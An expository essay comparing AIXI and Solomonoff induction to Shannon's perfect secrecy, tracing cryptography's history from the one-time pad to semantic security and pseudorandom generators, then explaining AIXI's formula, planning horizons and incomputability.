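# AIXI and other unbounded agent models as alignment's counterpart to Shannon's perfect secrecy

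## How cryptography went from perfect to computational secrecy, 1945 to 1988

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined exactly what it means for a cipher to keep a message secret. His standard, which he called perfect secrecy, holds against an enemy with unlimited time and computing power, but it is impractical for most uses. About 35 years later, cryptographers replaced it with a computational definition that was formally weaker but far more useful, because they could build practical schemes on it.

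AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. They have not agreed on an exact definition of success, but they have a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI predicts its surroundings by weighing every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to shorter ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward.

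The claim that AIXI and its relatives are to alignment what perfect secrecy was to cryptography has four parts: AIXI is exact, it assumes unlimited computing, nobody can use it as it stands, and a computational successor should follow, as one did in cryptography. The first three parts are descriptions, but the last is a forecast from a single precedent, so it matters what happened in cryptography and what cryptographers needed before the successor could appear.

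### Perfect secrecy and its price

Shannon, who had set out the same material in a confidential report in the mid-1940s, assumed that a sender and a receiver agree on a key in advance through a safe channel, such as a messenger. The sender uses the key to turn a message into a ciphertext and transmits it, perhaps by radio, where an enemy may intercept it. The enemy knows the whole system, including how likely each key is, but not which key the two parties chose. Shannon argued that this assumption about the enemy was safe because it was pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because the users of any system must expect the enemy to discover how it works eventually.

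Before intercepting anything, the enemy already has some idea of what the message might be. English text is likelier than gibberish, and "attack at dawn" may be likelier than "happy birthday". Write Pr[M = m] for the probability that the enemy gives to message m beforehand, and Pr[M = m | C = c] for the probability after seeing the ciphertext c. A system has perfect secrecy if, for every message and every ciphertext,

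Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m],

whatever the beforehand probabilities were. The ciphertext then leaves the enemy exactly where he was. Shannon gave a reason for thinking this the right definition and not merely a convenient one. If none of the enemy's probabilities change, then nothing he does can depend on what he intercepted. If some of them do change, there will be situations in which he acts differently, and in those situations the cipher has failed.

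The one-time pad, an invention of the 1920s, meets the standard. Take the four-bit message 1011 and a random four-bit key, say 0110. Add them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the ciphertext is 1101. The receiver adds the key again and gets 1011 back. Now consider an enemy who sees 1101. Had the message been 0000, the key would have been 1101. Had it been 1111, the key would have been 0010. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one key, and all 16 keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext 1101 turns up with probability 1/16 whatever the message is. It carries no evidence at all. (The pad works only once because anyone who adds together two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key out and is left with the sum of the two messages.)

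The drawback is the length of the key, and Shannon proved that no perfectly secret cipher can avoid it. Under any one key, different messages must go to different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Each message m must also be able to produce every one of those ciphertexts under some key, because an enemy who saw a ciphertext that m could not produce would rule m out. Since a single key takes m to only one ciphertext, there must be at least as many keys as ciphertexts, and hence at least as many keys as messages.

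If a one-gigabyte file could be any string of that length, sending it with perfect secrecy requires a one-gigabyte key (eight billion bits), which the two parties must exchange safely beforehand and never reuse. Compressing a message first can shorten the key, but Shannon showed that they still need one bit of key for each bit of information they conceal.

Shannon still saw uses for perfect systems, in correspondence between the highest levels of command and wherever the possible messages were few (a one-bit key is enough to hide a "yes" or a "no"). The comparison with AIXI is already a little loose here, because people have used the one-time pad for a century even though it is cumbersome, whereas no computer, however powerful, can run AIXI exactly.

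### What Shannon said about practical ciphers

The third part of Shannon's 1949 paper, on "practical secrecy", is directly relevant to how computational secrecy developed, but histories that jump from perfect secrecy to the 1970s leave it out.

Shannon began by observing that most ciphers lose their theoretical secrecy almost at once. In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter of the alphabet stands for another, about 30 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to determine the message uniquely. An enemy must still find that message, and the number of keys is a poor guide to how much work this takes. A substitution cipher has 26! keys, roughly 4 × 10^26, and a machine testing one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to try them all. But an enemy who could test guesses about parts of the key, and rule out half of the remaining keys each time, would need about 88 tests.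 Real codebreakers come closer to 88 tests than to trillions of years, because they can check a guess about a single letter against how often that letter occurs in English.

Shannon proposed measuring the work needed to break a cipher. A cipher's "work characteristic" W(N) is the labour, "measured say in man hours", needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext, averaged over all messages and all keys. A good practical cipher keeps W(N) high for as many letters as its users expect to send with one key. W(N) has to be based on the best possible attack, because designers had often built ciphers to withstand every known method and then somebody had invented a new one. Shannon wrote that "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily".

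Shannon saw two ways to be sure that a cipher would take a lot of work to break by any method. A designer could try to describe all methods of attack in terms general enough to cover whatever the enemy might think of, and then build the cipher to resist them. Or the designer could build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving "some problem known to be laborious". His example was a large system of complicated simultaneous equations. If breaking the cipher takes at least as much work as solving the equations, then whatever is known about how hard the equations are to solve also applies to breaking the cipher.

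That is the central idea of modern cryptography, and it was in print in 1949. Shannon had no way to make it precise, and wrote that the ideas were difficult to define sharply enough to yield theorems. Man-hours are not a mathematical quantity, and there was no theory of which problems are laborious or why. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of its input, did not yet exist. Computational secrecy came 35 years after perfect secrecy mostly because the mathematics needed to state it had to be developed first, and very little of that time was spent thinking of the idea.

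### A bounded enemy

By the 1970s that mathematics existed, at least in part. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) distinguished the two kinds of security in terms cryptographers still use. An unconditionally secure system resists every attack, however much computing the enemy does, because the ciphertext has several sensible readings and nothing singles out the true one. A computationally secure system would fall to an enemy with unlimited computing. Its ciphertext usually contains enough information to determine the message completely, and the system is safe only because working the message out takes too much computing.

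Diffie and Hellman wanted the distinction because they were proposing public-key systems. In such a system each user publishes an enciphering key, which anyone may use to write to that user, and keeps the matching deciphering key private. Two strangers can then correspond secretly without first sending anything by messenger. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that no such system can be unconditionally secure, because the public key determines the private one, and an enemy with unlimited computing could search through the finite set of candidates.

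In cryptography, the bounded version of the ideal could do things that the ideal forbids. Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, lists public-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom number generation among the tasks that are provably impossible against an enemy with unlimited computing power. This matters for any argument by analogy, because it shows that the bounded version of an ideal can be more than a weaker form of it.

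Cryptographers still had to find computations that are reliably hard, and Diffie and Hellman saw both promise and a serious gap in complexity theory. Complexity theorists had collected many problems that nobody could solve efficiently, but their results concerned the worst case, and they had few results about typical inputs. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, because a cipher that is hard to break for only a few keys is useless. In the knapsack problem, for example, the task is to find which numbers on a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list, but if the list is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, writing the total in binary gives the answer.

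Two years later, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published the first practical public-key system, now known as RSA, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978). The paper gave no definition of security. In RSA, the receiver multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, and publishes n and an exponent e. The sender raises the message to the power e and transmits the remainder after division by n. The receiver recovers the message with a private exponent d, which is easy to compute for anyone who knows the two primes. In the paper's small example, the primes are 47 and 59, so n is 2773, with e = 17 and d = 157.

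Rivest and colleagues wrote that there was no technique for proving an encryption scheme secure, so the only test was whether anyone could think of a way to break it. They cited the American Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had "certified" by spending seventeen man-years trying and failing to crack it. They showed that finding their own scheme's private exponent is as hard as factoring n, a problem mathematicians had worked on for three hundred years. They conjectured that every general method of breaking the scheme would also yield a way to factor n, but said they had been unable to prove it. They also took for granted that breaking the scheme meant recovering the message.

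### Partial information

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, objected to that last assumption. In the conference version of their work, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), they compared schemes like RSA to covering one's face with a handkerchief. It helps, but it does not fool one's mother, and strangers can still see height and hair colour.

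The mother stands for messages of a special kind. A function may be hard to undo for a typical number yet easy to undo for numbers that encode English sentences, which are a tiny and very orderly subset. The arguments for RSA did not exclude this. The height and hair colour stand for partial information. Even if nobody can recover the whole message, some fact about it may be easy to read off. For example, suppose a function sends x to the remainder of g^x on division by p, where p is a large prime and g is a suitable base. Recovering x is a famous hard problem, but anyone can find out whether x is odd or even. RSA itself, as Goldwasser notes, reveals the Jacobi symbol of the message, which is either +1 or −1. Such leaks matter in the application that interested the two students, playing poker over the telephone, because the game can't be played fairly if one bit of the ciphertext gives away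 the colour of a card. Richard Lipton had already found such a leak in an earlier scheme for telephone poker by the inventors of RSA.

Every deterministic public-key system has the same flaw, because it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. An enemy who suspects that the message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. To prevent this, Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, gave each message a great many possible ciphertexts, from which the sender picks one at random.

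Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time, using only squares and remainders. In an example with numbers far too small for real use, the receiver picks the primes 7 and 11, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n = 77 together with the number y = 6. The receiver chooses 6 because it is not a square modulo 7 or modulo 11. The nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and those modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9.

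To send a 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with 77 and transmits the remainder of r² on division by 77. To send a 1, the sender transmits the remainder of 6r² instead. With r = 2, the sender transmits 4 for a 0 and 24 for a 1. The receiver knows that the factors of 77 are 7 and 11, and divides the transmitted number by each. Dividing 4 by either factor leaves 4, which is on both lists of squares, so the bit was 0. Dividing 24 by 7 leaves 3 and dividing it by 11 leaves 2. Neither remainder is on the list of squares for its factor, so the bit was 1.

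| r | ciphertext for 0 | remainders mod 7 and 11 | ciphertext for 1 | remainders mod 7 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 (both squares) | 24 | 3 and 2 (neither) |
| 3 | 9 | 2 and 9 (both squares) | 54 | 5 and 10 (neither) |
| 5 | 25 | 4 and 3 (both squares) | 73 | 3 and 7 (neither) |

The message 101 might therefore encrypt to 24, 9, 73 one time and to different numbers the next. Even this toy version has 15 possible ciphertexts for a 0 and 15 for a 1.

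An eavesdropper who cannot factor n has to decide whether a number is a square modulo n without looking at the factors separately. There is one shortcut, the Jacobi symbol again, which anyone can compute quickly and which is −1 only for non-squares. But because 6 is a non-square for both primes, every ciphertext in the scheme has symbol +1, and exactly half of the numbers with symbol +1 are squares. The shortcut is worthless here. Gauss discussed the problem in 1801, and the best methods that anyone knew in 1984 began by factoring n. (Anyone can factor 77, of course. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. The price is bulk, since every bit of the message swells to the length of n.)

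### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali defined what it means for a scheme to leak nothing by comparing two games in which an adversary guesses a fact about a message m. The fact can be any function f(m), such as the whole message, its first bit or the colour of the card. In the first game the adversary knows only how likely each message is, so his best strategy is to guess the most likely value of f(m), which succeeds with probability p. In the second game he also has the public key and the ciphertext, and he may choose f after seeing the key. The system is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than p in the second game.

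"Efficient" and "noticeably" both have exact meanings. Let k be the security parameter, which sets the length of the primes. An efficient adversary A is a family of circuits whose size grows no faster than some polynomial in k, such as k² or k^10. The requirement is that for every such A and every constant d, once k is large enough,

Pr[A(public key, ciphertext) = f(m)] < p + 1/k^d.

The enemy's advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial. Removing the limit on A and requiring the advantage to be exactly zero gives Shannon's perfect secrecy. Goldwasser and Micali described their definition as a polynomially bounded version of his. The bound applies only to the enemy's effort, so the fact f may be anything, even something that no computer could work out from the message.

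They then proved that their scheme meets the definition, provided that telling squares from non-squares modulo n is hard. The proof shows how to use any program that breaks the scheme to recognise squares. Such a program might, for example, output a 1 ten percentage points more often for encryptions of one 1,000-bit message than for encryptions of another. Changing one bit at a time turns the first message into the second in at most 1,000 steps. Together the steps account for the ten points, so at least one of them accounts for at least a hundredth of a point, and sampling will find such a step. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. To test whether a number z (with Jacobi symbol +1) is a square modulo n, one encrypts the bits they share in the ordinary way, puts z in the place of the bit where they differ, and runs the program. The program receives an encryption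 of one message if z is a square and of the other if it is not, so its output gives a guess about z that is right very slightly more often than a coin toss.

A very slight edge is enough, because z can be turned into as many random test numbers as needed, all squares if z is a square and all non-squares if it is not. Each test number is the product of z and a random square, and it still has symbol +1. With n = 77, for example, multiplying the non-square 24 by the squares 9 and 25 gives 62 and 61, which are also non-squares. Running the program on a large batch of these products, and comparing how often it answers "square" with how often it does so on known squares, shows with near certainty whether z is a square.

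So for a given n, the problem is either hard in nearly every case or easy in every case. For this one problem, that closes the gap between worst cases and typical cases that had troubled Diffie and Hellman, but only when n is fixed. Nobody had shown that the problem is as hard for a typical n as it is for the hardest n.

This proves only that the scheme is as secure as one old, public problem in number theory is hard. Goldwasser calls such results proofs of secure design. She recalls that in 1976 hopes were high for an outright proof that certain computations need a vast number of steps, but no such proof came. She also points out that the definition of hardness applies only "once k is large enough", so a function could meet it and still be feasible to invert at 512 bits. Anyone who deploys a scheme therefore has to choose key sizes by other means.

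### How a short key can replace a long one

Shannon's theorem on key length still stands, and yet people now protect gigabytes with keys that fit on one line of text. They do it with a pseudorandom generator, which is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random. As Goldwasser sets out the idea, crediting Andrew Yao, a "test" is any program A, possibly with coin tosses of its own, that runs in polynomial time. Writing G(s) for the generator's output on a random k-bit seed s, and u for a truly random string of the same length, the condition is that for every test A and every constant c, once k is large enough,

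| Pr[A(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[A(u) = 1] | < 1/k^c.

Diffie and Hellman had already described how to use such a generator. The two parties share the seed as their key, run the generator, and add its output to the message bit by bit "in imitation of a one-time pad". The online textbook chapter *Cryptography* calls the result the derandomized one-time pad.

Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the message is a gigabyte. There are only 2^256 possible seeds, so at most 2^256 of the 2^8,000,000,000 possible pads can ever occur. A given ciphertext therefore rules out all but a tiny fraction of messages, and the system fails Shannon's standard. An enemy with unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep the one that produces sensible text. But an enemy who can neither try 2^256 seeds (a number with 78 digits) nor find a faster method cannot tell the impossible messages from the true one.

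The reduction starts by assuming that an efficient program can tell the encryption of some message m from a string of random bits. Adding m to a string and running the program on the result would then test whether the string came from the generator. The result is an encryption of m if the string came from the generator, and truly random if the string was truly random, as with the real pad. The test could therefore tell the generator's output from random bits, which by definition no efficient test can do.

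Computational secrecy depends on pairs of distributions that are mathematically very different but that nobody can tell apart in practice. Goldwasser reports a theorem that efficiently sampleable pairs of this kind exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Nobody had proved that one-way functions exist when computational secrecy was introduced, and cryptographers worked on the assumption that they do.

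### Three definitions that agreed

By the mid-1980s, perfect secrecy had more than one possible successor. Goldwasser and Micali had defined two, semantic security and polynomial security. Under polynomial security, no efficient adversary can find two messages whose encryptions he can tell apart. They proved that polynomial security implies semantic security. Yao had proposed a third definition in the spirit of information theory. In his definition, Alice has a long series of messages and wants to send Bob just enough bits for him to reconstruct them all in a reasonable time. The cipher is secure if giving Bob the ciphertexts beforehand doesn't reduce the average number of bits she needs to send.

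In *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, a master's thesis under Micali at MIT, Sloan (1986) asked whether several protocols that cryptographers had proved secure under polynomial security were secure in general or only in that particular sense. Sloan also asked how anyone could decide that a definition is correct, since a definition, unlike a theorem, cannot be proved.

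He answered by showing that the three definitions are equivalent, so a system that meets any one of them meets all three. Micali, Charles Rackoff and Sloan published the result as a journal article in 1988. One part of the proof is easy to see. Suppose an adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart. Suppose also that only those two messages can occur, each with probability one half, and let the fact f be which of them the sender chose. Blind guessing succeeds half the time and the adversary does better, so semantic security also fails. Conversely, if an adversary can extract a fact about messages from their ciphertexts, the adversary's answers must vary with the message, and sampling will find two messages for which the answers differ detectably.

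Sloan took the agreement among the three definitions as evidence that the right notion had been found. Each was meant to be as general as possible. One concerned what the enemy can guess, another what he can distinguish, and the third what he can compress. If the definitions had only reflected their authors' choices, there would have been no reason for them to be equivalent. This is a good argument, but it is somewhat weakened by the fact that the definitions were not equivalent as first published. Sloan had to repair some technical choices, which he described as minor, before the proof worked. Two of the three definitions also came from the same pair of people, so the independent evidence comes mostly from Yao's.

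The work also revealed a distinction that everyone had overlooked. The definitions can cover every message if the sender chooses the message before the receiver generates a key. But if the sender first looks up the key in a public directory, the message may depend on the key, and the guarantee can cover only messages that someone could efficiently compute from the public key. In the extreme case, the message is the receiver's own private key, and Goldwasser and Micali's proof no longer applies.

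All three definitions assumed an enemy who listens and computes but never interferes. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that this is only the most obvious attack, and that an enemy who takes part in the exchange as a user can break systems that withstand a listener. The equivalence of the definitions is evidence that cryptographers had correctly captured secrecy against an eavesdropper, but it could not show whether an eavesdropper was the right threat to worry about.

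### A test for successors

By 1988, semantic security had five things that perfect secrecy lacked or did not need. A proposed successor to AIXI can be checked against the same list.

1. A stated bound on the enemy. The definition holds against circuits of polynomial size and promises nothing against larger ones. "Realistic attackers" would not have done.
2. A tolerated error. The enemy may gain something from the ciphertext, so long as the gain shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter.
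3. A named hardness assumption. Recognising squares modulo a product of two primes is a specific problem that outsiders can attack, and if they succeed everyone will know what has fallen with it.
4. A reduction. There is a proof that converts any efficient break of the scheme into an efficient solution of the named problem.
5. Agreement among independent definitions. People who started from different intuitions about secrecy arrived, after small repairs, at the same class of systems.

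Only the word "enemy" needs translating for alignment. In cryptography, the enemy is clearly the one with limited computing power. A definition for AI agents has to specify whether the limit applies to the agent itself, the people who check its work, or an adversarial environment that could mislead it.

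## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, 1960 to 2007

AIXI, the ideal compared here to perfect secrecy, builds on a general method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff presented at a conference at Caltech in 1960. He published the method in 1964, in two papers that count as the beginning of algorithmic information theory, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. In 2000 Hutter combined the method with a rule for choosing actions to create AIXI.

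Any rule for continuing a sequence has to choose among explanations that fit the data equally well. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, gives the example of 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because 2k is simpler. Solomonoff found an exact definition of "simpler" that applies to every sequence.

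### Programs as hypotheses

A universal Turing machine can run any program, much like an ordinary computer with unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine U print x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times in a loop. A typical string of coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits.

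Shannon also measured information in bits, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) notes that his theory and Kolmogorov's are not interchangeable. Shannon's measure depends on how likely a source is to send each message, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string and needs no source. The choice of universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a fixed translator.

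Solomonoff's universal prior turns program length into probability. Feed U a program made of fair coin tosses, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that U needs to read before it has printed x.) The coin produces a given 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and a given 11-bit program with half of that. Every program that fits the data stays in the sum, and short ones count for most. To predict the next bit, divide: the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one, and Solomonoff rescaled them.

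By his own account, Solomonoff presented few rigorous results in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The theorem that justifies his method came 14 years later.

### How wrong the universal predictor can be

Suppose the bits come from a source μ, possibly random, that a program can simulate, such as a biased coin, a weather model or the digits of π. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes μ, say 1,000 bits. The predictor knows nothing about μ, but Hutter sets out the argument in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that it will soon predict almost as well as someone who knows μ exactly.

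The coin tosses that U reads might happen to spell out the 1,000-bit program for μ. The chance of that is 2^−1000, and when it happens, U's output begins with x exactly as often as the source's does. So for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x),

up to a constant factor. The share 2^−1000 is absurdly small, but it is fixed, and does not shrink as the sequence gets longer.

A predictor that gives probability p to the bit that then occurs incurs a log-loss of log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty, one bit for a fifty-fifty guess and 6.6 bits for an event that the predictor had put at 1%. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive predictions, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the universal predictor's total loss on x is log₂(1/M(x)). The total loss of a predictor that knows the source is log₂(1/μ(x)). By the inequality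 above, not knowing the source adds at most K(μ), the length of the source's shortest description, to the total loss. Here that is 1,000 bits, whether the sequence has a million bits or a trillion.

It remains to turn log-loss into ordinary error. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the prediction is z, the expected extra log-loss at that step, in natural logarithms, is at least 2(y − z)². With y = 0.9 and z = 0.5, for example, the extra loss is 0.37 and the lower limit is 0.32. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, in natural units. Adding up all the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

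expected total of (y − z)² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ),

plus a constant that depends only on the machine. For a 1,000-bit source, the right-hand side is about 347. (Some papers print twice this figure, because they add up the squared errors for 0 and for 1 separately.)

An infinite series of squared errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink toward zero. A prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so errors at least that large occur at most about 34,700 times on average. Hutter proved a related bound on the number of wrong guesses. If the informed predictor makes a million wrong guesses, the universal predictor makes at most about 38,000 more. If the sequence is fixed, as with the digits of π, the informed predictor makes none and the universal predictor is expected to make at most about 693.

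The bound limits the total error, but not when it occurs. A short program can print zeros for the first 10^100 bits and ones from then on. When the change comes, the universal predictor will be confidently predicting another zero.

The guarantee also applies to M itself, which real predictors only approximate. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied predictors whose total log-loss exceeds the ideal's by at most η bits, on average over sequences drawn from the universal prior. They showed that such a predictor's total squared error on a particular source μ can be of the order of K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), and that infinitely many sources reach this level. Their construction picks an opening string that is very rare under the universal prior but certain under one source, and has the predictor give each next bit even odds for a long time after that string. This adds very little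 to the average log-loss but causes a large squared error on that source. Averaged over all sources by prior weight, the extra squared error is only of the order of η.

In cryptography, semantic security allows an attacker a small advantage, but it limits that advantage for every message an efficient sender could choose, including rare ones. A close approximation of the universal predictor has a comparable guarantee only on average across sources.

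### From predicting to acting

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) first observed that unlimited computing power would not make artificial intelligence trivial. It would settle chess, since a machine could search every possible game, but not how to drive a car, because nobody had stated exactly what problem a driver solves. Hutter offered AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem of AI, and it plays much the same role as Shannon's definition of secrecy.

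In Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but it may be zero or two if they are biased, which a good player notices after a while.

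AIXI's hypotheses are again programs, except that these programs take actions as input and print observations and rewards. If m is the last cycle of the agent's life, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice in cycle k in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

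- The last sum collects every program q that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. Each counts for 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program loses half its weight for each extra bit. Programs that contradict what has already happened drop out, and this is all the learning that AIXI does.
- The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end.
- The pairs of "max" and "Σ" are the planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return in a cycle, and each max picks the best action for that cycle given everything before it. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to act again.
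- "arg max" means that the agent takes the action for which the whole expression is largest.

Suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that one cycle remains. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the 10-bit program, the environment gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". Under the 12-bit program, it gives 3 for "right" and 0 for "left". The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for going left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left. If it then receives no reward, that rules out the 10-bit program, and AIXI would go right in any further cycle.

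A small change to the example shows how the agent plans. Going left now gives a reward of 1 under both programs, so it reveals nothing about which is correct. Going right still gives 3 under the 12-bit program and nothing under the other. With one cycle remaining, left is better, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.6 for right. But going right shows which program is correct, and from then on the agent can collect 3 per cycle if the 12-bit program is correct and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4.

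| cycles remaining | always left | right first, then whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 |

With three cycles left, AIXI tries "right", even though it expects a loss at first. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because its formula already values information by the future reward it can bring. With two cycles left, the plans tie exactly, and such ties affect whether any machine can compute AIXI's choices.

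### How far ahead to plan

The example also shows how much depends on the number of cycles remaining. Hutter called the planning horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He considered the choice of universal machine minor, but it later proved to be significant too.

A fixed lifetime m works if it is known. The usual alternative is discounting, in which a reward loses, say, 5% of its value for each cycle of delay. But someone has to choose that rate, and a rate of 5% amounts to a horizon of about 20 cycles. Hutter also considered a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarked that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

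Letting the horizon go to infinity can fail completely, although it looks like the cleanest choice. Hutter imagined an agent that may take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100, since alternating two days of work with four of rest would give a total reward of only 72. An agent with a longer life should work longer before stopping. If the agent plans for an endless life, it always does better to work one more day first, so it never takes a holiday or receives any reward. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly, so the universal prior is not the cause. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove to be a side issue or a central one.

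### A measure that AIXI tops by construction

Legg and Hutter proposed that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over environments μ.

The sum runs over all computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

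No agent scores higher than AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure. To get the highest possible total, an agent must do what AIXI does: weigh each environment by its simplicity, discard those that contradict its experience, and take the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is because they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

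AIXI and the measure that ranks it first come from the same set of equations, so its rank is not the kind of evidence that Sloan found for semantic security, where definitions from different starting points picked out the same ciphers. Anyone who rejects the weights 2^(−K(μ)) can replace them with others, and a different agent will come first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, used to justify the weights.

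Several earlier definitions of intelligence had mentioned limited resources, but Legg and Hutter concluded that including them would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limits, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call machines that used it unintelligent. And nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter agreed that efficiency is a key goal of research, but kept it out of the definition.

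They supported this choice by comparing it to the definition of randomness. A truly random sequence has no regularity, and no one can check for every regularity. But if people defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They wrote that this would completely undermine the definition.

By then, cryptographers had spent two decades building on such sequences, the outputs of pseudorandom generators, which pass every efficient test. Legg and Hutter's warning is sound for a fixed list of tests, which a designer can study and cheat, but it loses its force when the definition covers all tests below a stated limit on computation. Their argument about the rat is reasonable as a defence of a definition of intelligence, which was their purpose, and they were not defining safe behaviour. But it steers research away from putting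 the bound into the definition, the step that proved so productive in cryptography.

### How far out of reach

No computer can calculate K, M or AIXI's actions, however much time and memory it has. The obstacle is the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of H's output, so H would be wrong about D.

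To find K(x), one would run every program shorter than the shortest one known to print x. Some would still be running after a year, and any of those might yet print x. With H, one could discard the programs that never stop and wait for the rest to finish. Without H, no program can compute K for every x. Suppose a million-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to find the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and print that string. The string would therefore have a description of little more than a million bits, which contradicts its complexity of more than a billion.

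An algorithm can approximate the prior M from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

The error bound implies that the predictions cannot be computable. If they were, one could program a source that computes each prediction and then outputs whichever bit was given the lower probability. The source would be computable, so the total squared error on it would have to be finite. But the predictor would give every actual bit a probability of at most about one half, so its error would never shrink toward zero and the total would be infinite. The same argument rules out any computable predictor with this guarantee. It resembles Shannon's theorem on key length in that both identify a drawback shared by every method that meets the standard.

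Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the same kind of trap to show that AIXI is not computable. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, another program could simulate AIXI and serve as an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from that policy. AIXI would follow its own policy and receive no reward, so its expected reward from continuing would fall toward zero. But this environment is computable, so it holds a fixed share of the prior, and the expected reward from departing is at least that share. Once the expected reward from continuing fell below that share, the best action would be to depart, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy was optimal.

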